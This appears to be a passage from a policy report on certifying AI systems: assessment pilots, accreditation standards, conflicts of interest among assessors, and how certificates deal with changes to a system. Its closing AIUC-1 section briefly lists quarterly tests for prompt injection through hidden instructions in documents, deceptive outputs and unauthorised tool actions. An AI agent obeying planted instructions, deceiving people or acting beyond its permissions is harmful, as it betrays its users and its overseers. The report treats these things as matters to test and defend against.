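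A few of the problems came from testing an unfinished standard. Participants had to join the Canadian drafting committee before they could read the draft, which delayed the project, and they worried that the criteria might change. The standard was published in December 2023 (Sigman, 2025, *ISO 42001*), so later applicants have not had these problems.

### Carnegie Mellon's framework

The Canadian assessors began with a standard and asked for evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, begin by finding the people responsible for a system and interviewing them. Their framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an outside assessor four tools:

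- **A responsibility matrix** sets out how involved each group should be at each stage of a system's life. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects.
- **An interview protocol** contains questions for each group, covering everything from why the organisation wanted the system to how it monitors the results.
- **A maturity matrix** describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for many aspects of each stage.
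- **A report template** includes recommendations and an overall grade. The lowest grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The others mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or meets best practice.

The maturity matrix grades process and outcome separately. One aspect, for instance, is whether a system suits the way an organisation works. A team that has thought this through and won approval for its plan can get the top score for process, but the outcome is still "lagging" if the old way of working was better.

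Two of the researchers tried the framework on real systems, in interviews of one to two hours each.

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing assistance tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private firm | Public agency |
| Status at the time | Decommissioned | In testing |
| People interviewed | 4, none of them end-users | 7, including 3 end-users |
| Problems uncovered | Leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI; there was little evidence that the project was feasible; the firm had not properly consulted the intended users | An end-user had no way to get concrete information on the tool's effects; three successive teams had worked on it |

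Users received the tagging tool poorly in testing, and the firm never put it into service. A designer of the tool described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", a problem that testing how accurately it tagged documents would not have uncovered. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors start while an organisation is still deciding whether it needs a system, when the project is easy to abandon. Starting early also lets assessors interview people before they leave or forget. One interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work done long before, a problem that EmoPy's assessors had also encountered.

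The trials covered only part of the framework. The researchers did not collect the data, performance records or documentation of either system, so they learned little about how well the maturity matrix grades outcomes. In a commercial assessment, such limited access might force the assessor to give the lowest grade. The researchers also interviewed nobody who needed housing. One end-user, who had struggled with some of the questions, doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. Only the housing tool gave the maturity matrix a fresh test, because interviews about the tagging tool had helped to shape it.

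Six specialists from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit then gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes. Some trusted professionals to correct their own errors, while others expected assessors to differ in their judgements and thought an error could be severe if the system was risky. One specialist thought the framework too general. Another could not imagine any of their former employers submitting to a third-party assessment, arguing that internal teams know the business better.

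These opinions come from specialists who had not used the tool. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance.

### Deciding what counts as AI

Like ATB, AstraZeneca had trouble with its list of models. The drug company, which has more than 76,000 employees, had not even agreed internally on what belonged on such a list. In late 2021 an outside professional services firm audited AstraZeneca against the company's own principles for ethical data and AI. The audit was for the company's decision-makers and did not lead to a certificate. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, observed the preparations and the audit over 12 months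 and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

AstraZeneca's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that the team didn't do AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistical techniques.

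The company used examples instead of a definition to show when its AI rules apply. They do not apply when a researcher runs a statistical test while analysing data, but they do when software runs such a test automatically and the result helps decide which arm of a clinical trial patients join. This approach is practical because it directs attention to the effect on people, and employees can apply it without a theory of what AI is.

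But examples are not an inventory, and without one the auditors depended on AstraZeneca's business areas to choose which projects to examine in detail. A manager with an untidy project could have put forward a better one, and the auditors would have had trouble noticing.

### Systems from outside suppliers

AstraZeneca's rules call for robust, inclusive datasets. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied that AstraZeneca had no access to it and that they would have to ask the external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to the systems it builds itself, its departments may outsource their riskiest projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures. A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, so that is the time to secure an assessor's right to question the supplier.

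Suppliers can also be too closely involved in an assessment. Z-Inspection is a network of volunteer researchers and practitioners who assess AI systems, usually against the European Union's ethics guidelines. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) reviews five of the network's assessments. Four covered healthcare systems, including software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and the fifth covered a system that monitors the health of heather fields from satellite images.

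After assessing a system that was already on sale, the network decided to keep outside vendors off its assessment teams. In some cases, all communication with the vendor went through the organisation using the system. This protects the assessors from the vendor's influence, but they get technical answers second-hand, from people who may not fully understand them.

Suppliers also came up in the Carnegie Mellon interviews. Three of the six specialists suggested changes for companies that use other firms' models, such as a separate role for the "integrators" who build those models into a product.

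### Specialists with different vocabularies

EY's discussions about "bias" took place within one assessment of one bank. Z-Inspection's teams bring together doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists, so they run into differences in vocabulary more often. In its largest case, an assessment of software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts in separate groups identified over 50 issues. Many of these overlapped, but each group used the jargon of its own field. The team wrote language-processing software to find similar descriptions, then agreed on a final list by discussion.

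Vetter and colleagues now recommend teams of 10 to 20. Their sample team has 15 members:

| Role | Number |
|---|---|
| Team leader | 1 |
| Person who takes minutes and organises material | 1 |
| Representatives of the organisation responsible for the system | 2 |
| Specialists in the field, such as radiologists | 3 |
| Technical experts | 3 |
| Representative of end-users | 1 |
| Ethicists | 2 |
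| Lawyers | 2 |

The sample has no separate place for patients, although the paper elsewhere lists representatives of affected people among the roles a team requires. It includes two people from the organisation being assessed. Vetter and colleagues describe the five cases as both self-assessments and independent. The assessments work more like a peer review with the author present than like third-party certification.

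Some disagreements were useful. Experts assessing a tool for recognising malignant skin lesions had good arguments for two opposing views, and their discussion led the tool's owners to reconsider its main goal. AstraZeneca's auditors found that research staff, who often work with patients' data, understood risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. If an assessor asked both departments whether they had "assessed the risks", both could honestly say yes but mean different things.

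### Looking behind the documents

The trade magazine Editor & Publisher had a much lighter assessment, based on a checklist. Its editor-in-chief, Gretchen Peck, said in the Alliance for Audited Media's announcement that one of the most valuable parts was looking beyond the written policies at "how our practices really worked".

Peck said the magazine already had a strong foundation, but the announcement does not say what the magazine refined. The details may be in the management report, which, according to the Alliance for Audited Media, sets out its work and findings. The magazine's publisher, Mike Blinder, said Editor & Publisher wanted to go through the review it was encouraging other publishers to consider. This gave the magazine a reason to speak well of the experience.

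At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the ethics principles with their teams, and business areas to develop ways of following them. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. Even so, when the auditors arrived, parts of the company had still not heard of the document that set out the rules, which reading the policies alone would not have revealed.

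The auditors there learned most from open questions and follow-ups, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. A checklist is easier to apply consistently, but an employee can answer yes to every item without explaining anything. Z-Inspection's teams noticed that the owners of a system tended to decide how its intended use was described, sometimes without experience of its wider effects. The teams now ask for verifiable claims, such as how many more cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise with the software, rather than a general claim that it helps them.

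AstraZeneca's audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three to four people working full-time. About four full-time staff had also coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. Even so, the audit was fairly light and involved no technical tests of individual models. One participant heard only questions about assumptions and documentation and did not see what they had to do with AI.

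### Lessons that belong to one sector

ATB had advantages in its assessment that few other companies have. Banks have long used statistical models to make decisions, and ATB already had a team that reviews models independently of the people who build them. ATB still needed considerable effort to go through its existing documents and prove that it complied. The Standards Council of Canada suggests that certification could give smaller organisations a useful grounding in AI governance, but the pilot did not test this because no small organisation took part.

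Assessing medical AI requires several kinds of doctor, because a general physician and a dermatologist may expect different things from the same skin-lesion tool, and doctors who treat different populations may notice different gaps in it. Rules that delay a medical AI system may also put patients at risk. AstraZeneca, as Mökander and Floridi point out, uses AI to detect dangerous reactions to drugs. In the COVID-19 case, Z-Inspection's ethicists had to weigh the usual patient consent procedures against the need to train software quickly.

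Media certification raises questions that a bank or hospital would rarely face. Under the Alliance for Audited Media's rules, a publisher must label a realistic image generated from a prompt, even if an artist retouched it afterwards. It must also label a synthetic voice speaking words that a real person never said, even if that person agreed. It need not label an article just because a journalist used AI for research or editing. The alliance developed the scheme with its publisher, marketer and agency members (Alliance for Audited Media, 2025), which helps to explain why the rules suit newsrooms so well. It also means that companies the scheme may certify helped to set its requirements.

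### What willing participants cannot reveal

The organisations in these cases agreed to an assessment, and most had prepared for one. AstraZeneca had commissioned its own auditors, ATB had been working with the scheme's owner, and Z-Inspection relies on the owners of AI systems to request an assessment. Companies with poor records or something to hide had good reason to stay away, so the difficulties that these cooperative participants reported are likely to be worse elsewhere.

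Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their process depends on good faith, since owners can withhold information or ignore the recommendations. A pilot with honest participants cannot show how often an assessor would catch a dishonest one. To find out, a scheme owner could plant known faults in a practice file, such as a test report for the wrong version of a model, and count how many assessors notice them.

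No assessor refused a certificate in any of these evaluations. The clearest negative verdict was on EmoPy, whose developers had not applied for certification. It is still unclear how a certification body would respond if a paying customer failed and objected.

The Canadian pilot also set out to learn whether the standard is clear enough for different certification bodies to reach the same result, but it left this question open because only EY assessed the bank. To test consistency, two assessors would have to judge the same evidence separately, and their agreement would have to be compared with the level expected by chance. If each assessor marked 90 of 100 requirements as met at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so agreement on 85 would be little better than chance.

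Volunteers may also work differently from commercial assessors. Z-Inspection's experts are unpaid, and the network sometimes could not find qualified people with time to review code or test security. Paid assessors might do those checks, but might also skip them to meet a deadline.

The accounts include little from the people affected by these systems. ATB's customers did not say whether the suggested conversations were useful to them, and nobody asked housing applicants how the agency's tool had affected them. Mökander and Floridi chose to study the difficulties of carrying out an audit rather than its effects on how AI systems behave. To measure those effects, researchers would have to follow the systems and the people subject to them long enough after an assessment to see whether anything had changed.

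## Who may certify, and what keeps them independent

Most AI ethics schemes are voluntary, so a company can usually start issuing certificates without anyone's permission. Buyers then have to tell competent certification bodies from those that pass any paying client. Older industries rely on accreditation for this. Accreditation now exists for AI too, but it mainly covers certificates about how an organisation manages AI, and much less those about the ethics of a particular system.

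### How accreditation works

An accreditation body examines a certification body much as the certification body examines its clients. It first reviews the applicant's documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's national accreditation board, lists the requirements clause by clause. The applicant notes where its manual addresses each one, and the board's assessors mark whether it complies. Accreditation bodies also watch the applicant's auditors at work, a practice called witnessing.

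Accreditation applies only to the standards that the accreditation body examined. Schellman, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 but works on AIUC-1 without accreditation. National accreditation bodies recognise one another's decisions under an international arrangement. TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, reports that a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over this arrangement in January 2026.

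An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its approval of a certification body. The CDEI considers removing poor certification bodies important for improving the whole system, but it is hard to tell how often they are removed. ANAB publishes its suspensions of bodies that certify management systems. For the seven most recent, from October 2022 to October 2025, it lists the reason as "voluntary" in six cases and "financial" in one. The auditing may have been good, or bodies in difficulty may have stepped back before ANAB acted.

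Three international standards contain most of the rules. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, so it is the natural choice for certifying a single AI system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies reproduce much of the wording in their checklists, such as IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) and the *HKCAS 013 Annex II Checklist* from HKAS in Hong Kong.

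| | ISO/IEC 17065 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | What ISO/IEC 42006 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Product, process or service | Management system | AI management system |
| Forbidden work for clients | Designing, making, supplying or maintaining what the body certifies, or advising on it | Management-system consultancy and internal audits | Consultancy on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk |
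| Gap after earlier advice | Set by the scheme or the body, often two years | Normally two years | No change |
| Who decides | Someone who took no part in the evaluation | Someone who took no part in the audit | Requirements for the knowledge of reviewers and decision-makers |

ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a review by someone who took no part in the evaluation, though the reviewer may then make the certification decision. IEEE's certifier has a similar role. ANAB allows no exceptions to this review and requires the reviewer to have full information about the evaluation, so knowing only that a product already holds another certificate is not enough.

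A product certification body also needs a mechanism to protect its impartiality, such as a committee of clients, consumer groups and regulators. No single interest may dominate the committee, and the body's own staff count as one interest. If managers ignore its advice, the committee can go to the accreditation body or the authorities. When a paying client appeals against a refusal, people who had no part in the original certification must make or approve the decision on the appeal.

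Some ethics schemes would have to change to meet these rules. Under ISO/IEC 17065, certifiers must not require applicants to belong to an association, but the Responsible AI Institute offers TrustX only to members.

ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific about who may audit. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
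- at least 24 hours of training in audits and their management;
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years.

One year is a short time to learn how a model can go wrong. The list does not require a background in ethics or social science, although the team as a whole must know about bias, impact assessment and good practice for trustworthy AI in the client's industry. Team leaders normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, information-security audits can count instead, presumably because few people had audited AI management before.

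The standard also requires the client to report, before an audit, any relevant information it cannot show the certification body, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot do an adequate audit without that information, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

The standard for bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17065, dates from 2012 and may soon change. A final draft of its successor, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), was open for public comment from August to October 2026.

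### Which certificates have accreditation behind them

By late 2026, accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was routine in several countries. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body for the standard, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the pilot had given the council enough evidence to set requirements for auditors' competence, and that MHM then had to move to the final text of ISO/IEC 42006.

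In Britain, UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has ended and that the operations team now manages assessments. UKAS had announced earlier that the pilot's first group had seven certification bodies, with 12 more in line behind them. One of the seven, BSI (2026), now also holds accreditation from the Dutch and American accreditation bodies, and ControlCase (2026) gained accreditation from ANAB in August.

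Some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates come from unaccredited bodies. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap offers from certifiers whose competence and impartiality have not been independently checked. MHM competes with those firms, but the warning is sound.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires even an accredited certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. For certificates about ethics in particular, or about individual systems, buyers mostly depend on the scheme owner:

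| Certificate | Who vouches for the assessor |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 from an accredited body | A national accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 from a body without accreditation | The certification body itself |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE, which authorises assessors and certifiers |
| RAISE Pathways and TrustX | The Responsible AI Institute |
| Ethical AI Certification | The Alliance for Audited Media, whose staff do the reviews |
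| AIUC-1 | The scheme owner, which authorises audit firms |

A certifier with a good reputation has some reason to protect it. IEEE, for example, would lose more than certification fees if people found out that its mark meant little. But outsiders rarely see enough to judge a certifier's work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found that companies advising on ethical AI governance revealed little about how they carry out evaluations.

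Buyers can look up a certifier in the accreditation body's directory, but they need to check which certificate the accreditation covers. TRECCERT, for instance, has ANAB accreditation to certify people in ISO/IEC 42001. A consultant with that certificate may work for a firm that has no accreditation to certify anyone.

Accreditation could extend to individual systems. Canada's pilot reviewed ATB's recommender system along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065. Sartoretto reports that ISO/IEC 42001 proved too general for riskier uses. For those uses, ISO/IEC 42001 should be paired with sector-specific schemes that have testable criteria, as in food safety.

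### Where the conflicts of interest lie

The client usually chooses and pays the certification body, which creates commercial pressure. A small assessor with ten clients of equal size would risk a tenth of its income by failing one of them, and more if that scared off other clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes this dependence among the small organisations that assess AI companies' models. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not affect its impartiality, but it still allows the client to choose and pay the body.

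An assessor who recommended a fairness measure to a developer will find it awkward to conclude a few months later that it was the wrong one. The standards forbid a certification body to advise its clients, but ISO/IEC 17065 is less strict about related companies. A large inspection group could advise a developer through one company and certify the product through a sister company, as long as the people who manage, review and decide on certification take no part in the advisory work and the advisers take no part in theirs. For management systems, the group would normally have to wait two years between advising and certifying.

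A scheme owner that assesses under its own scheme can be lenient in two ways, by passing weak applicants or by writing weak criteria. Weak criteria are harder to notice, because every certificate will be correct by the scheme's own rules. Accreditation would not necessarily prevent this, because ISO/IEC 17065 lists the development of certification requirements among the activities that a certification body's management may oversee. However, the owner is publicly associated with the result, whereas a certification body working under someone else's scheme can blame the criteria.

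Independent assessors know less about a system than the people who built it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, describes internal evaluations as currently more mature and warns that pressure to open them to outsiders may discourage honest self-examination. It still concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, since companies may be more forgiving of themselves.

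### How much help a first-time applicant should get

IEEE's assessors comment on a file while the applicant is still improving it, and EY helped ATB identify suitable controls. This help is defensible because few applicants have been through an ethics assessment before, and the criteria can be vague. If certifiers are not allowed to help at all, companies that can afford consultants will pass more easily than small firms with equally good systems.

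The standards allow certifiers to explain a requirement but not to solve the client's problem. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors may clarify requirements and explain their findings, but must not suggest the cause of a failure or its solution. ISO/IEC 42006 also permits public training courses with generic information, and preparatory work to set the audit's scope and check whether the client is ready. It prohibits company-specific advice, and it prohibits internal audits even when the certification body calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

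Under these rules, an auditor of the Vienna email classifier could ask for proof that employees correct its mistakes, but could not recommend a particular program for logging the corrections, because the same auditor would later have to judge the log. Asking for proof can come close to giving advice, since a client who is told exactly what is missing can often guess what to do next, but the client still has to choose the solution and defend it.

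Scheme owners could reduce the need for private help by publishing their full criteria, with worked examples of good and bad evidence. Every applicant would get the same advice, and no assessor would become invested in a particular applicant's success. Applicants who need more help can hire a consultant at extra cost, though the standards forbid a certification body to suggest that using a particular consultant will make certification easier or cheaper. Canada's pilot banned coaching, and ATB, a bank, managed without it, but few small companies have a bank's staff and experience.

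### What leniency costs

Suppose 100 systems apply for certification and 60 of them meet the criteria. A careful certification body passes 95% of those 60, or 57. It also wrongly passes 20% of the other 40, or 8. Buyers see 65 certificates, of which 57 are deserved, so they can be about 88% confident that a certified system meets the criteria.

A lenient body passes the same 57 good systems but also 60% of the others, or 24. Now only 57 of 81 certificates are deserved, and confidence falls to 70%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a system meets the criteria once the buyer knows it has a certificate. If *L* is the share of inadequate systems that pass, then:

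P(meets criteria | certificate) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + *L* × 0.40)

A buyer who knew only that a system had applied for certification would already be 60% confident. The careful body's certificate raises that by 28 percentage points, and the lenient body's raises it by 10. The lenient body still has 16 more satisfied clients, and its certificates look just as good.

Leniency would also change who applies. Good suppliers might avoid a lenient certifier, leaving it with mostly poor ones, just as owners of good used cars may stay out of a market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad.

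| | Careful body | Lenient body | Lenient body with weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants that meet the criteria, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Deserved certificates | 57 | 57 | 38 |
| Undeserved certificates | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| Confidence in a certificate | 88% | 70% | 51% |

In the last column, a certificate is hardly better than chance. The CDEI worries about this kind of "race to the bottom" because buyers disappointed by poor certificates may stop trusting good ones too.

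### Evidence from privacy seals and pollution audits

Something similar seems to have happened with online privacy seals. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, with other sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

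Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe verified little, so the seal attracted sites with particular reason to want one. The comparison cannot prove this, because nobody assigned the seals at random. Spyware and spam also fall somewhat outside what a privacy seal covers, and nearly 95% of the certified sites had neither problem. Still, sites with the seal were not safer on average than sites without it.

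A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing the way auditors were hired and paid would make their reports more honest. The two-year trial involved 473 industrial plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group of 240, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the other 233 came under a new system with four changes:

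1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

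The old arrangement in Gujarat closely resembles the usual one in AI certification, so the result should worry scheme owners. But the trial tested the four changes largely as a package and cannot show how well each works alone. A regulator also received the reports, which gave plants a reason to clean up that holders of voluntary certificates may lack. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but two honest assessors might disagree about whether a developer has justified its choice of fairness measure.

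### Which remedies fit AI

Separate reviewers are the easiest remedy to introduce, and accredited bodies already have them. They are better at catching what an assessor overlooks than at countering commercial pressure, because the reviewer usually works for the same body, which could still lose the client.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to the Gujarat reform, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would no longer pick a firm they expected to be lenient, and new audit firms would have income that did not depend on pleasing one large customer.

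However, the fees would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, whereas the plants in Gujarat could not choose which group they joined. Assigning auditors also requires enough competent ones to choose from. The CDEI notes that very strict accreditation standards could keep out start-ups with better methods, while lax ones would let in poor certifiers.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random selection of assessments, would suit most schemes, even those that let clients choose their assessor. In the example above, a team that re-examined 30 certificates from each body would expect to find about four undeserved ones from the careful body and nine from the lenient one. With only ten certificates from each, it would expect about one and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small scheme may therefore need several years of certificates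 before back-checks reveal much. If the criteria require judgement, the second team should record its reasons so that the scheme owner can distinguish carelessness from honest disagreement.

Publishing methods costs less and lets outsiders do some of the checking. Gerchick and colleagues could find random numbers and missing data in New York's hiring audits only because employers had to publish summaries. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certification bodies to provide information on request about their evaluation procedures, funding sources and fees. They normally keep what they learn about a client confidential, so a buyer can find out how an assessment works but not its findings. Scheme owners could also make a published summary a condition of certification.

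### The dispute over independence in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in the field were arguing about what makes an AI assessor independent. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticised a White House accord with large AI companies because it called for independent assessments without defining independence or saying who was qualified to do them. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope and reports favourably on a developer's safety controls. If the firm had helped to design those controls, its objectivity would be doubtful, and customers might take its limited findings as approval of the whole system.

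Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation would be a further check where appropriate. Desai adds that the real test comes when an assessor finds something the developer doesn't want to hear.

Desai runs Schellman, and the article discloses that the firm sells accredited assessments of this kind. Stricter definitions would bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. The article also praises a new offering that includes AIUC-1 certification, for which Schellman is an authorised auditor. The criticism still holds, because the firm in the example would break rules that already apply to accredited certifiers of AI management systems. But even with disclosure, quality review and accreditation, the developer could still choose and pay its assessor, as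 the control plants in Gujarat did.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, raised broader doubts in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published two weeks before the accord. In it, Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". They note that proposals for outside assessment range from private organisations that verify particular claims to a government body that approves systems before release. Some proposals would place outside assessors within AI companies, where they would see more than a visitor but would also work every day beside the people they were judging.

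The group agrees that outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest. Its companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Independence does not help with that. The piece cites New York's law on hiring software as an example of a poorly designed requirement, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Even if the city assigned auditors by lottery and paid them from a central fund, they would still have to calculate the same impact ratios.

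## What happens to a certificate when the system changes

TÜV SÜD's certificate for Digicust covers version 06.2024 of one product. It doesn't show whether later versions are better or worse. Even a competent and independent assessor's verdict applies only to one version of a system, in one setting, at one date. Retraining a model can alter its answers to thousands of inputs, the same software can be harmless in one department and dangerous in another, and customers, language and methods of attack change even if the software doesn't.

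Cybersecurity certifiers have the same difficulty with products whose many components keep changing. The CDEI observed that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may have to expire. For example, a statement that a model finds 59% of mobile cranes may be wrong after the next update. The CDEI suggested assessing such a product as a whole instead of focusing on individual metrics, which makes certificates last longer but leaves them less informative.

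### Which changes the certificate holder can detect

| Change | Example | Can the certified organisation detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A developer retrains an email classifier on last year's messages | Yes, if it does the training itself |
| Drift in the data | Customers start writing about a new heating subsidy | Only by monitoring inputs and results |
| New use | A department uses the classifier to decide which complaints to read first | Only if the department reports it |
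| Update to a supplier's general-purpose model | A supplier changes the language model behind a product but keeps its name | Only if the supplier announces it or the organisation runs its own tests |

Drift is easiest to notice when employees correct the software. Suppose a company's software sorts 1,000 emails a day and staff normally move 50 of them to another category. That number would vary by about 7 from day to day by chance, so 80 corrections several days in a row would be a clear warning. Hiring software lacks this signal because rejected applicants rarely get the chance to correct it.

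An organisation can check for a supplier's update by running the same set of cases every week. Language models often vary a little between runs, so it first needs to measure the normal variation. If two runs on the same day give different decisions in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a run a month later differs from the first in 90, something has probably changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the new decisions are worse, so somebody still has to read a sample of the 90.

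### What a scheme can do about changes

An expiry date is the simplest control because it works even if nobody notices a change. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years and need annual upkeep, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. A shorter term limits how outdated a certificate can become but requires more of assessors' time for renewals.

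Surveillance audits are smaller checks made while a certificate is valid. If a model changes at a random time, the next audit will come six months later on average if audits are annual, or about six weeks later if they are quarterly. A surveillance audit of a management system may not examine the changed model, because the certificate guarantees nothing about any specific system, as UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state. The auditor can still ask for a list of recent changes and check whether the company followed its own procedure for a few of them.

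A certifier can cover the time between audits by requiring organisations to report significant changes. *Changes that affect the certificate*, the terms of the healthcare certifier AACI, shows how this works outside AI. The certified organisation notifies AACI, which reviews the change and decides whether it requires another audit. AACI always audits new processes that the organisation wants to add to the certificate. But an organisation can only report changes that it knows about and recognises as significant.

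The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns AIUC-1, addressed the second problem in a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter a system's risks, the effectiveness of its controls or an earlier assurance conclusion. A company might need a new assessment to tell whether a change meets that definition, so AIUC also lists triggers, including a new model version, different instructions to the model, new tools or permissions, a different customer population and a serious incident. AIUC would usually reassess only the affected parts, provided the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. This is sensible advice to financial firms, but it is not part of the conditions for holding an AIUC-1 certificate.

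Automatic retesting reduces the need to decide which changes matter. For instance, CertX's software retests a model whenever its code or data change. The software can find only the problems its tests measure, and it would need another trigger to retest after a change at an outside supplier.

If a system no longer meets the criteria, the certification body can suspend the certificate until the holder fixes the problem, reduce its scope, or withdraw it. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires certification bodies to retain authority over these decisions and to have a legally enforceable agreement with each client. A company can leave an old certificate on its website for months, so a public register should show buyers the current status and, ideally, the version assessed.

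### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 has more frequent outside tests than the other schemes described so far. According to Schellman, companies with several agents typically certify the highest-risk ones first. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's evidence. An outside firm such as Schellman or BSI audits the policies and controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls BSI's part the "Operational Controls Audit".

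The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas, leaving out two that AIUC has merged into others:

| Area | Requirements | Closest to ethics | Closest to security or business risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customers' data; leaks of personal information | Trade secrets, copyright and passwords |
| Security | 10 | None directly | Attacks, access rights and insecure code |
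| Safety | 12 | Bias, deception and other harmful outputs; human review | Answers outside the agent's intended subject |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented answers that mislead people | Unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Naming a responsible person; telling people they are dealing with AI | Supplier checks, logs and plans for failures |
| Society | 2 | Help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | None directly |

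Some of the requirements closest to ethics are optional. According to AIUC's submission, a company may select the requirements for human review of high-risk outputs, ways for users to intervene, and documents explaining how a system works. The standard requires every company to prevent harmful outputs, including biased ones, but lists detecting discriminatory patterns only as something a company "may" do. That emphasis fits the makeup of the AIUC-1 Consortium, which helped shape the standard and, according to KPMG, includes more than 250 chief information security officers and other security leaders.

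Outside testers must check at least every three months for:

- resistance to attacks, such as hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads;
- harmful outputs, including bias and deception;
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope;
- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified;
- invented answers, known as hallucinations;
- unauthorised use of the agent's tools, such as sending a payment.

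For harmful outputs, the standard gives the example of ToxiGen, a benchmark built from toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A hiring agent could do well on it and still rank women's applications lower than men's without writing anything offensive. The company could list unequal selection rates among its own high-risk outputs, and the testers would then have to examine them every quarter. A buyer who cares about fairness should ask whether the company listed them.

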